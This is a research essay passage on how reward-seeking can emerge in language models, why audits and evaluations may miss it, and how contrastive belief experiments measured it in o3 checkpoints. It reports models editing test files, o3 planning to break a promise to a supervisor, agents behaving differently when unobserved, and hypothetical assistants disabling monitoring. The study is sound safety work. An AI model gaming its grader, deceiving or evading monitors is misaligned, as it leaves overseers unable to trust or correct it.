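Chance also affects when the switch happens. Real training uses a limited number of attempts at each step, and if the AI seeks reward in 0.1% of attempts, only about 6% of batches of 64 will contain any that do. In simulations with small batches, Geodesic found that runs from the same starting point could have quite different outcomes, depending on what the AI happened to try early on. A company could therefore train the same assistant twice and see the switch in only one of the runs.

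### Why more kinds of task could matter

So far the skill gap has been constant, but ordinary skill improves with practice. In Meinke's model, both skills improve faster the more attempts use them. If *s* and *l* are sigmoids of their own variables, *x* and *y*, the same reasoning gives

d*x*/d*t* = *p s*(1 − *s*)

d*y*/d*t* = (1 − *p*) *l*(1 − *l*)

at equal learning rates. While reward-seeking is rare, the AI gets almost all of its practice at ordinary skill.

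Suppose reward-seeking attempts succeed 90% of the time and ordinary ones 50%, and reward-seeking starts at a share of 0.1%. Ordinary skill catches up after about 13 units, which removes the pressure toward reward-seeking. By then, the share of reward-seeking has grown only to 0.1002%. Reward-seeking would win here only if ordinary skill improved several hundred times more slowly.

Training on many *environments*, or kinds of task with their own rewards, can change this result. Thinking about what the grader wants is useful for a coding problem, a legal summary and a question about sleeping pills, while knowing how to treat a sprained ankle helps in very few environments. The tendency to seek reward might therefore *transfer*, so that reinforcing it in one environment also strengthens it in others, while ordinary skills have to improve separately in each.

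In the extreme case, the tendency transfers completely and ordinary skills don't transfer at all. With *N* environments like the one above, *z* grows *N* times as fast, but ordinary skill still needs about 13 units to catch up. Reward-seeking passes 50% before then only if there are at least about 580 environments. (This ignores the small improvement in reward-seeking skill while reward-seeking is rare.) Once reward-seeking passes 50%, it gets more practice than ordinary skill and stays ahead. If it starts at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, it needs about 5,700 environments.

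Meinke calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins the *critical diversity*. In the post's simulations, making reward-seeking rarer at the start raises the critical diversity, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern also holds when transfer between environments weakens as they become less similar, as long as reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills.

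Reward-seeking can also become dominant without any initial advantage, if the AI improves at it faster than at ordinary approaches. One commenter suggests that thinking about reward might help an AI find effective strategies and apply what it learns in new settings, but also thinks it quite plausible that motives specific to one kind of task would do this better.

As argued earlier, approval covers graders' mistakes on many topics at once. Transfer adds to this argument, because what the health assistant learns about approval in one area would strengthen its use of approval in the others. But many honest abilities also transfer, such as careful reasoning, which helps with almost any task. If careful reasoning improved everywhere at once, adding environments could raise *l* as quickly as it strengthened reward-seeking.

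### Reasons to expect a slower change

Meinke presents the model as a way to generate hypotheses and warns against taking its details too seriously. The model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that transfers add up. It also assumes that getting better at ordinary work doesn't help with reward-seeking, which is clearly wrong for the health assistant, because it needs medical knowledge to write answers that convince patients. Correcting this assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. Another commenter wants the model to include a penalty for each skill. If reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill, the AI may do better by improving that skill than by learning to think about reward as well.

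How sudden the switch is depends heavily on how rare reward-seeking is at the start. If it starts at 5%, it reaches 10% in only about 12 units, so there is no long quiet period before the 27 units in which it takes over. Language models are trained on a lot of text about tests, grades and incentives, so reward-seeking may well start above 0.1%.

How sudden the switch looks also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The toy model has a long wait because tiny gradients cause tiny updates. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, which removes much of the difference in update size. In the extreme case where *z* rises at a constant rate of 1, going from 0.1% to 10% takes 4.7 units of time and going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4. A real network is somewhere between this case and the toy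 model, since the same parameters also receive gradients from everything else the model is learning. It is therefore hard to predict from the toy model alone whether retargeting would look like a jump or a steady climb.

Meinke proposes testing the model on language models that developers have deliberately trained to seek reward some of the time, so that researchers can measure the starting share, the skill gap and the transfer. Some evidence from a simpler setting already suggests that this style of modeling can work. Brown and Young described the preferences of their maze agents with a few hidden variables and simulated how training would change those preferences to increase reward. The simulation predicted the agents' choices between unfamiliar objects well, including for kinds of training sequence it hadn't been fitted to. But the agents' early preferences also held back new ones. Similarly,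 a concern for approval might add little to a concern for welfare that already earns good ratings 97.3% of the time.

The changes measured in language models during training also look more gradual than the toy model's curve. Zhang and colleagues trained models on narrow harmful datasets and found that, in most cases, broad misalignment rose smoothly as the training error fell. Misalignment could still rise quickly over time, because the error sometimes dropped quickly and then leveled off. Reward-seeking also appears to grow gradually across the few checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 that researchers have examined.

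If all of a model's attempts followed the curve in the table, a handful of evenly spaced checkpoints would probably show very little reward-seeking and then a great deal, with few values in between. Several intermediate values are therefore evidence against one abrupt switch across the whole model, but weaker evidence against many separate switches. If an assistant abruptly switched to seeking approval on questions about drugs one week, diets the next and surgery a month later, its average reward-seeking across all subjects would rise steadily. Testing each subject separately, at checkpoints saved close together, would show the jumps.

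## Why the switch may not show in behavior

Even if the company saves a checkpoint every few minutes, its tests can reveal a jump only if they include questions where welfare and approval lead to different advice. If every question is about sprained ankles, the health assistant will give the same answers before and after the switch.

### Why identical answers are no evidence

Let *W* be a rule that always picks the answer that is best for the patient, and *A* a rule that always picks the answer patients will rate highest. Take any set of questions on which *W* and *A* pick the same answers. Any score that depends only on the answers is then the same for both rules. The answers also can't tell the company which rule the assistant follows. By Bayes' theorem,

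odds of *A* over *W* after the test = odds before the test × P(answers | *A*) / P(answers | *W*)

and the last fraction is 1. If the company thought at first that *W* was four times as likely as *A*, it should still think so after reading a million conversations about ankles.

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, apply this reasoning to models that obey a rule only when someone might notice a violation. Their example is an email agent with a rule against disclosing private messages. It forwards none while people review its traffic, but once the review stops, it forwards some to restart a stalled negotiation. Training can't penalize this, because it uses only behavior that gets scored. Baum and colleagues add that training would update this agent and a fully obedient one identically. That seems too strong, because two networks can give the same answers using different weights,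 and the same score can then change them in different ways. Training may therefore favor one of them, but we can't tell which from the scores.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* about the human simulator, an AI that reports what a person would believe instead of what it knows. Suppose the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between AIs that perform optimally in training, it may still produce the simulator, so even perfect feedback during training doesn't guarantee honesty. However, the theorem gives no probability for this outcome, and real training methods aren't indifferent, since they favor whatever a network learns most easily.

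Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the grader makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that performs optimally will copy them. Real models fall short of optimal performance, so the result doesn't rule out an assistant that still pursues human welfare and gets slightly lower ratings for it.

### How many conversations an audit needs

Suppose the assistant has switched to approval, and this changes its advice in a share *e* of conversations. If auditors read *n* conversations chosen at random, the chance that none of them contains changed advice is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this has to be at most 0.05, so

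*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*) ≈ 3/*e*

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *e*) is about −*e* when *e* is small.

| Share of conversations with changed advice | Conversations to audit |
|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Medical researchers use the same calculation for rare complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* warns surgeons that a complication can happen even if it never occurred in a series of operations, and recommends estimating the highest rate consistent with the data. If the health company audits 3,000 conversations and finds nothing wrong, the rate of bad answers could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 per million conversations.

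The calculation depends on the audited conversations being similar to those the assistant will have later. If a sleep clinic starts sending its patients to the assistant, the old audit provides little evidence about how it will behave with those patients.

Auditors can write a hundred questions about sleeping pills and similar cases in which they expect welfare and approval to conflict, instead of choosing conversations at random. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* recommends looking for this kind of evidence because it can distinguish between explanations of a model's behavior, while a description of typical behavior may not. Targeted questions are much more efficient where they work, but auditors can write only the cases they have thought of.

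### When the auditor makes the same mistakes as the grader

The auditors also have to recognize a bad answer when they read one. If they recognize only one in ten, they need ten times as many conversations, or about 30,000 when 0.1% of answers are bad. That sample would contain about 30 bad answers, and they would notice about three. If they also wrongly objected to 1% of the good answers, those three would be mixed in with roughly 300 false alarms.

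The problem is even worse if the auditors like the same answers as the original raters, as they probably would if the company hired ordinary patients. The audit would then favor the assistant whose goal has switched, and a larger audit would make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

Training can also make auditors less reliable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the model better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. The models are old now, and people with more time or better tools might do better. The experiment also doesn't show what the model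 was aiming at, since it could have picked up a persuasive style without any concept of its judges.

Doctors who followed patients for several months would have information that neither the patients nor the auditors had when they read the advice. But follow-up is slow, and reports of harm after release are incomplete. As Baum and colleagues point out, developers learn only about harms that are large enough to notice and that someone traces back to the AI.

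Retraining the assistant on the audit's findings can make later audit results look better than they should. Suppose the assistant gives bad advice on 100 topics, and the auditors can recognize it on 70 of them. The company retrains the assistant until it does well on those 70. The next audit finds nothing, because the auditors can't recognize the bad advice on the remaining 30. Baum and colleagues describe this as selection for passing detection. The retraining is still worth doing, since the assistant now harms people on fewer topics, but the clean result is no evidence that its advice on the other 30 is good.

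### Why adding the missing cases can fail

The obvious remedy is to add training cases in which the two concepts lead to different actions. This helped with CoinRun, where the game itself checked whether the agent had reached the coin.

Suppose the health company adds 1,000 questions about sleeping pills and has pharmacists grade the answers. An assistant that aims at patients' approval will score badly on these, so training will tend to change its goal. But an assistant that aims at the approval of whoever is grading can give the pharmacists the warnings they want without changing its goal. If it mistakenly expects patients to grade these answers, it will learn from its low scores that pharmacists grade questions about drugs. It then warns the man about his pills but keeps reassuring people about alcohol, because patients still rate those answers.

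More varied data can separate welfare from the approval of any particular group, but not from the grader's verdict in the same way, because every new label is itself a grader's verdict. Højmark and colleagues give this as a reason reward-seeking may be hard to remove. They cite some preliminary support from Schoen and colleagues (2025), whose alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

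Training might change the model's goal as well as correct its picture of the grader. Suppose the model's choices depend partly on welfare and partly on the expected verdict, and it reassures someone because it wrongly expects the pharmacists to prefer that to a warning. The part that follows welfare favored the warning, so the low score would also tend to make training strengthen that part. New cases are therefore most useful while the model still misjudges its graders, because as it gets better at predicting them, it makes fewer mistakes that training could use to change its goal.

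Christiano and colleagues considered whether much better labels would keep the reporter in their vault example from simulating a person. They tried three improvements:

- *Let the person who planned the tampering label the result.* This person knows about tricks that an observer would miss. But a reporter could simulate an ideal observer who checks for every trick a person could think of.
- *Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding before they label anything.* The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person that this process can produce. It would still fail to report tampering that relies on something the predictor knows and these people don't.
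- *Search directly for the picture of the world that lets people make the best predictions.* The best one might have no place for familiar things such as diamonds, in which case people could no longer use it to say where the diamond is.

After each improvement to the labeler, training could still produce a reporter that simulates the improved labeler. But these are worst-case arguments, and better labels help even where they don't restore the intended goal. An assistant that predicts the verdict of a well-informed medical panel gives much better advice than one that predicts star ratings, and it errs only where the panel would.

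The company could also disguise its tests as ordinary conversations. Baum and colleagues object that a disguised test is still a scored conversation, and that a model can learn whatever features distinguish it from an unscored one. Their argument seems weaker if the company picks real conversations at random and reviews them only after they have ended. The assistant then couldn't tell from a conversation whether it would be reviewed, so it couldn't behave well only in the reviewed ones. It could still exploit the reviewers' mistakes.

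### Why alignment evaluations have the same problem

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It usually has a grader, so a reward-seeking model that recognizes the evaluation has a reason to behave well in it. If the company asks the health assistant about sleeping pills and an expert scores the answer, the assistant may warn against the pills for the same reason it reassures patients. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, a model decides to follow users' preferences because it expects graders to reward that.

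Models can often recognize evaluations. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which the best model scored 0.83 at telling transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use, compared with 0.92 for people. (The score is the chance of ranking a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5.)

This makes improvements hard to interpret. Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. The model also mentioned that it might be in an evaluation more often, in 4.5% of cases instead of 2.3%, and Baum and colleagues report causal evidence that such awareness reduces covert behavior. The 2.2-point rise in stated awareness could account for only a small part of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions, so awareness could explain most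 of the improvement only if the model often left it unstated.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) considers whether a model trained on beneficial traits scored better on evaluations because it recognized that it was being evaluated. The researchers ruled out more frequent refusals as the explanation, because the model also did better when they compared only answers that weren't refusals. Awareness of evaluations is harder to rule out this way, since it may leave no trace in the answer.

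### When a model would give itself away

This argument may seem too strong, because if the grader's errors cause the switch, the switch must change the model's behavior in the cases with errors. Otherwise, training would not have favored it.

This reply is correct, and it's useful when the errors are fairly common and the auditors don't share them. In the example with 10,000 ratings, welfare and approval conflict in 3% of cases, so about 100 random conversations would probably include a conflict, and a pharmacist would notice the bad advice. But the pharmacist couldn't tell from that answer whether the assistant aims at approval or has only learned an exception about sleeping pills. The reply doesn't apply if the grader was right in every training case and the model came to follow the grader's verdicts because they were easier to predict than welfare. The model would then behave flawlessly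 in cases like those in training.

Another reply is that real models will sometimes misjudge their graders. An assistant that wants high ratings might flatter a patient who hates flattery, or ask for five stars in a conversation that nobody can rate. Højmark and colleagues note that current frontier models seem to make mistakes about whether graders are present and what they reward. They add that any model can be wrong about its target, and further training usually reduces such errors.

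Misjudgments of this kind are therefore most informative early in training or when the grader is unfamiliar. The pattern matters more than any single case. An assistant that aims at welfare but knows too little medicine would probably give bad advice that sometimes pleases patients and sometimes annoys them. If the assistant had reason to think patients would like 57 of its 60 bad answers, ignorance would be an unlikely explanation, although a habit of reassuring people could produce the same pattern.

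### Whether an invisible switch is harmless

The switch does no harm if the assistant behaves just as one that cares about patients would in every situation it will face after release. But a company that has seen no difference so far knows only about the situations it has tested.

Models with different goals can behave almost identically in training and very differently afterwards. Suppose three versions of the health assistant earn the same ratings. One pursues high ratings, one pursues long-term power and expects good ratings to get it released, and one has habits that please patients. Then the company gives the assistant access to its computer systems. The version pursuing ratings might change the stored ratings, and the version pursuing power might disable the monitoring software. The version with habits would probably do neither, because its training gave it no habit for this situation.

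Even someone who knows a model's goal may not be able to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that wants good outcomes and has learned exactly how well two treatments work for its usual patients. It then has to treat people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The AI might believe that the first treatment will now help 20% of them and the second 80%, or that the first will help 80% and the second 40%. Both beliefs fit everything it has seen and done, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose. Past behavior can sometimes rule out a choice, and this is more likely if the new condition was already common in the earlier data.

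An unintended goal can be harmless under the right conditions. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that an AI preference that takes little to satisfy is no more dangerous in itself than human hunger. It becomes dangerous when incentives make escaping the developers' control the best way to satisfy it. An assistant that wants high ratings could therefore be safe as long as good advice is the best way to get them. To rely on this, the company would have to keep the assistant's powers limited and its graders well informed. It would also have to keep grading after release, because an assistant that cared only about ratings would have no reason to give good advice once they stopped.

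## Measuring whether a model follows its grader

To find out whether the health assistant aims at welfare or ratings, the company has to change what the assistant believes about each and see whether its advice changes. One way is to train two copies of the assistant to hold opposite beliefs.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research applied this approach, called a *contrastive belief update*, to real models in July 2026. The models wrote computer code, and the beliefs were about what a grader rewards and what users or developers want.

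### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers changed the models' beliefs using *synthetic document finetuning*. They first described a fictional world in which some claim is true. A language model broke the description into separate facts and expanded them into news articles, memos, academic papers and forum threads, producing about 4,600 documents for each belief. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict this text, as in pretraining. In one document, a script for a programming video, code in a certain style passes 96% of the grader's quality checks. In another, a transcript of a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman insists on double quotation marks. None of the documents shows an AI acting on the belief, because the model might then simply imitate that AI.

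Most of the beliefs were about three stylistic choices in the programming language Python. A program can build a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or step by step in a loop. It can put text in single or double quotation marks. It can handle errors gracefully or stop at the first one. All of these options are acceptable, so a model has little reason to prefer one except to please someone.

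At first the researchers gave models a belief about only one authority at a time. This didn't work when they tested it on models they had trained to please a known authority. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional EU law required list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Its behavior changed about as much whichever authority the documents described, so the change didn't reveal whom it was trying to please.

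Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. Similarly, if the health assistant learned that the reward model favors long answers, it might write longer ones because it inferred that patients like them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, mentions that training on documents about comprehensions might instead just make a model more likely to think of them.

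The solution was to train each copy on documents in which the grader and users prefer opposite styles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies therefore see plenty about both styles, including which one users prefer. The researchers tested the grader's preferences against those of three other authorities: people who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and the fictional EU law, which they expected to matter least.

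If *R*₁ is how often the first copy writes comprehensions and *R*₂ is how often the second copy does, the measure is

gap = ln(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂))

Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%. The terms are then 0.85 and −0.85, so the gap is 1.7 in the grader's favor. A negative gap would mean that the model sides with the other authority. Subtracting the percentages would be simpler, but it would hide large effects when a style is very rare or very common. An increase from 1% to 9% multiplies the odds by almost 10, while an increase from 46% to 54% multiplies them by less than 1.4, although both are 8 percentage points. (The researchers smooth the rates slightly, since a rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make the gap infinite.)

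The method works only if the models act on the false beliefs as if they were true. Højmark and colleagues cite Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that beliefs implanted this way hold up under hostile questioning and affect behavior on indirectly related tasks. However, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers tried to use implanted beliefs to prevent the broader misalignment that can follow when a model learns to hack its rewards. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking is compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find flaws, but this did not prevent the misalignment.

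That experiment also used ordinary web text and a special marker at the start of each document. Højmark and colleagues left both out because their models often stated the new belief when asked but failed to use it when working. So the negative result may not apply to their method. If the beliefs they implanted were also shallow, the most obvious effect would be to make the gaps too small.

### Models with a known target

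To check that the gap measures the right thing, the researchers needed models whose target they already knew. They made three from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They instructed it to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership in tasks where pleasing each required something different, and kept the attempts where it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those attempts so that pleasing the chosen authority appeared to be the model's own aim. For each authority, they trained a separate copy of the model on the edited attempts. When they asked directly, the grader-pleasing model named its target in 99% of answers, the leadership-pleasing one in 94%, and the user-pleasing one in 82%.

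On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. For example, the copy of the grader-pleasing model whose grader rewarded comprehensions used them 81 percentage points more often than the copy whose users preferred them. On three other sets of tasks, the method also worked for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader on average.

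Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and OpenAI had trained it to rank company policy above users' requests, so training had to overcome both tendencies. In earlier trials, more varied training data also reduced the lean toward the grader. This explanation is plausible, but they gave it after seeing the result. The documents could also favor the grader for every model, for instance if the ones about graders were more convincing.

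However, the user-pleasing model leaned less toward the grader than the original model did on all four sets of tasks, so the method detected the direction of the change even where its final answer was wrong. Changes between two versions of a model are more trustworthy than the gap for a single version, because a constant bias toward the grader would largely cancel out when the two are compared.

These were also easy cases, because the models had learned to reason openly about whom to please. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that such training may create surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

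### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained two models from each checkpoint for each combination of three styles and six pairs of authorities, which made 36 models per checkpoint and 144 in all. They tested these on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten sets also involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitor, but for this measurement the researchers scored only the style of the code.

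Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, whichever authority the researchers set against the grader. The gaps between the other authorities were small and changed comparatively little. For each set, the researchers also estimated the probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first:

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
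|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The increase was clear in the first two sets and uncertain in the fourth. In the tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. Across the ten sets not listed separately, 20 of the 30 probabilities were above 0.95. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the results differ so much. The sets with weaker results may elicit less reward-seeking, or the models may have recalled the documents less often there.

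These probabilities account for the limited number of answers but not for chance differences between training runs, since each combination was run only once. The researchers repeated one combination five times on a smaller model, and the final rates were within 4 percentage points of each other. The five runs shared most of their documents, so independent runs would probably vary more.

### When the belief is about honesty

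It may not be very worrying if a model lets its grader decide between single and double quotation marks. Even a model that cares about its users might do so, because the choice hardly affects them. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment. The first copy came to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the second copy came to believe the reverse.

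They tested the copies on the coding tasks with a promise. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but to get access, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can keep the promise and report that it couldn't finish, or it can break the promise. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which it did the latter:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
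|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both cases. It usually broke its promise when it believed the leadership wanted honesty, and usually kept the promise when it believed the leadership wanted the task finished. In one transcript the researchers selected, the model recalls that the leadership treats any lie as a failure. It then reasons that the grader only runs tests on the code, makes the promise, and plans to break it, which it calls explicit deception.

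The late checkpoint had already broken the promise about as often before it saw the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. Its behavior changed because it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break the promise much less often than it originally had. Højmark and colleagues suspect that thousands of documents about honesty made both checkpoints think more about honesty in general.

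The same pattern appeared in a task where the model is penalized unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The two copies differed slightly at the early checkpoint and greatly at the late one. The results from these two tasks are the study's most relevant to safety, but the evidence is narrower than for coding style. It comes from only two of the four checkpoints and one pair of authorities, and the promise task closely resembles situations described in the documents.

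### Other reasons the gap could grow

The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents' content more often in its reasoning. On the ten tasks with ethical conflicts, about 11% of the longest fifth of its reasoning texts mentioned it, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint. The gap could therefore have grown because the late checkpoint more often recalled the documents when they were relevant, rather than because it gave the grader more weight.

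To test this, Højmark and colleagues kept only answers in which the model had correctly recalled at least one authority's preference and got none wrong. The average gap still grew, and the probability that it did was at least 0.997 for each of the other authorities. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tasks, and none on several. The rare early answers that mention an authority may also be unusual in other ways.

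When the models did mention an authority, it was nearly always the grader. How much this weakens the result depends on what one wants to measure. A model that thinks of its grader more often, and acts on that thought, is more reward-seeking by the study's definition, even if it gives the grader no more weight each time. But this could happen without any change in the model's ultimate goals, just as a doctor who starts a job with constant inspections will think about inspectors more often without caring any less about patients.

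Some other explanations look weaker. The increase remained when the researchers compared answers with similar lengths of reasoning, and when they used plain percentages instead of log-odds. The late checkpoint found the documents slightly less believable, but the drop was about the same for each authority. The researchers haven't yet tested whether a model that gets better at programming would respond more to *any* authority on code. They suggest a test that puts the grader's preferences in conflict with Python's official style guide. If the late checkpoint favored the grader in that test too, this explanation would be much less likely.

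A more serious problem is that the results differed in a simpler version of the experiment, in which the researchers trained no copies and described the conflict between the authorities in the prompt. Both checkpoints again leaned toward the grader. But when the conflict was in the system or developer part of the prompt, the early checkpoint leaned more strongly. When it was in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users grew from 56 to 69 percentage points, while the gap between the grader and the leadership stayed about the same, at 50 and 48. Five other prompt-based tests also gave no consistent ranking of the checkpoints.

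Højmark and colleagues trust the version with documents. They argue that a model may see a conflict in its prompt as a test and respond to what it thinks the testers want. Results from GPT-5.5, a later model, give this some support. With the conflict in the user's message, it leaned toward the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points against the two other authorities. When the researchers added one line to make it think about whether it was being tested, it leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points. The late o3 checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which could have made its gaps smaller.

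These are good reasons to distrust the prompt-based results, but part of the argument is that those results contradict the expectation that reward-seeking grows during training, and the study set out to test that expectation. The prompt-based version had also passed its own check by correctly identifying targets that the researchers had given models through instructions. Both methods passed such checks and still disagree about o3, which is a reason to be less confident in the increase until someone tests it in a third way.

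### Models trained to cheat on tests

Some of that further evidence comes from two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems, rewarding any solution that passed automatic tests. Both models, gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, learned to change the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to both models before and after this training, again using the same documents.

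One test measured how much a model's use of comprehensions on short Python tasks shifted toward the grader, averaged over the three other authorities. Training to cheat raised this shift from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. These results fit Redwood Research's independent impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to reward-seeking more strongly.

The documents were about coding style and didn't mention the tricks the models had learned. A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain why a model started writing lists in the style its grader favors. Training on a flawed grader therefore seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in general, at least when they write code.

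The increase also appeared in most of the other task sets. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the tasks with a promise, where some gaps were smaller or negative but very uncertain. Comparing the size of Kimi K2.5's gaps with those of gpt-oss-120b is not very informative, because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi K2.5 has no obvious connection to either.

This experiment gives cleaner evidence than o3 does that training can cause reward-seeking, because the comparison isolates the effect of rewarding cheating. But in nearly all of the training, the model could openly fool the grader. The health company's ratings conflict with welfare in 3% of cases, and this experiment doesn't show whether so few conflicts would have a similar effect.

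### Whether the goal moved

Growing reward-seeking isn't necessarily retargeting, which would require o3's choices to have depended on an intended concept first. To see what the gaps can show about this, suppose that the log-odds of an action go up by *g* if the grader rewards it and down by *g* if the grader rewards the alternative, and that another authority's wishes have the same kind of effect with a strength of *d*. The first copy then has log-odds of

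*c* + *g* − *d*

where *c* is the model's usual tendency, and the second has *c* − *g* + *d*. Subtracting gives a gap of 2(*g* − *d*). The method therefore measures how much *more* influence the grader has than the other authority. A gap of zero could mean that both have a strong influence or that neither has any.

The promise experiment has a gap of 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, so *g* − *d* rose from about 0.4 to 2.1. Three explanations fit these gaps equally well. The leadership may never have had any influence while the grader's rose from 0.4 to 2.1, which would mean the model came to care about its grader without losing anything. The grader's influence may instead have been 2.1 all along while the leadership's fell from 1.7 to zero, which would mean the model stopped caring about what its developers wanted. Or the model may have been retargeted, with the grader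 gaining influence as the leadership lost it.

The coding-style experiments narrow this down a little, because they also compare the other authorities with each other. If users and the leadership had lost much of their influence, their lead over the fictional EU law should have shrunk, unless the law lost just as much. But the gaps between these three were small throughout and changed comparatively little. So the grader's influence on style probably rose, while users and the leadership had never had much more influence than the fictional law. It seems more likely that the model gained a concern for its grader than that this concern replaced one for its users.

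The early checkpoint already leaned toward the grader in the promise experiment, so if it ever followed the leadership, it changed before the first measurement. The study doesn't show what goal the model had before then. The model may have had a weak concern for several authorities, a set of coding habits, or an interest in its grader from earlier training. These checkpoints had no safety training, so OpenAI may never have tried to give them a firm concern for people's welfare that later training could displace. It is also unknown how much of the effect would remain in the released o3.

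The study also doesn't establish why the late checkpoint follows its grader. It may want approval for its own sake, or it may expect approval to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. It may also have learned separate ways of behaving for settings that look like tests. Redwood Research suggests that developers could probably notice simple reward-seekers, at least at first, by using "honest tests", which openly offer a model reward for behaving badly. But this may work poorly on the o3 checkpoints, because they reason at such length about a test's purpose that it's hard to tell why they chose an answer.

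The method has other practical limits. The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Training on the documents can change more than beliefs. In a separate test, the three models with known targets chose what their authority wanted in about 70% of cases before that training and in only 37–46% afterwards, although each still favored its own authority over the others. If the method finds no gap in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their procedure many times to get reliable results. They expect that more capable models may eventually notice that someone has implanted a belief, although when they scanned about 80,000 answers with automatic graders, they found only one in which a model seemed to doubt the implanted information.

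No other group seems to have published a replication, but the documents are public, so researchers could repeat the experiments on open models. A direct test of retargeting would start with a model that clearly follows the intended concept. The health company could train its assistant to imitate good doctors, then apply the method before and after training on star ratings, using opposing beliefs about harm and ratings. If the gap began clearly on the side of welfare and ended clearly on the side of ratings, this would be strong evidence that the assistant's advice had come to depend more on ratings than on welfare. To find out whether its concern for welfare had also weakened, the company would have to change the assistant's beliefs about harm while keeping its beliefs about ratings the same.

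## Signs of the grader inside the model

A contrastive belief update can show that a model's behavior follows its beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't show what happens inside the network. Other researchers have looked more directly for signs of the grader in models' written reasoning and activations.

A retargeted goal may be hard to find even when it uses a familiar concept. If training reuses a concept from pretraining, such as approval, researchers can learn in advance how the network represents it and then watch for it, which they couldn't do for a goal that no human language has a word for. But the concept can also be active when it isn't the goal. The health assistant presumably represents approval whenever someone asks about an angry boss or a disappointed parent. Researchers would have to find a connection between approval and the assistant's choice of advice, and that connection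 may not look like anything familiar.

### What models write about their graders

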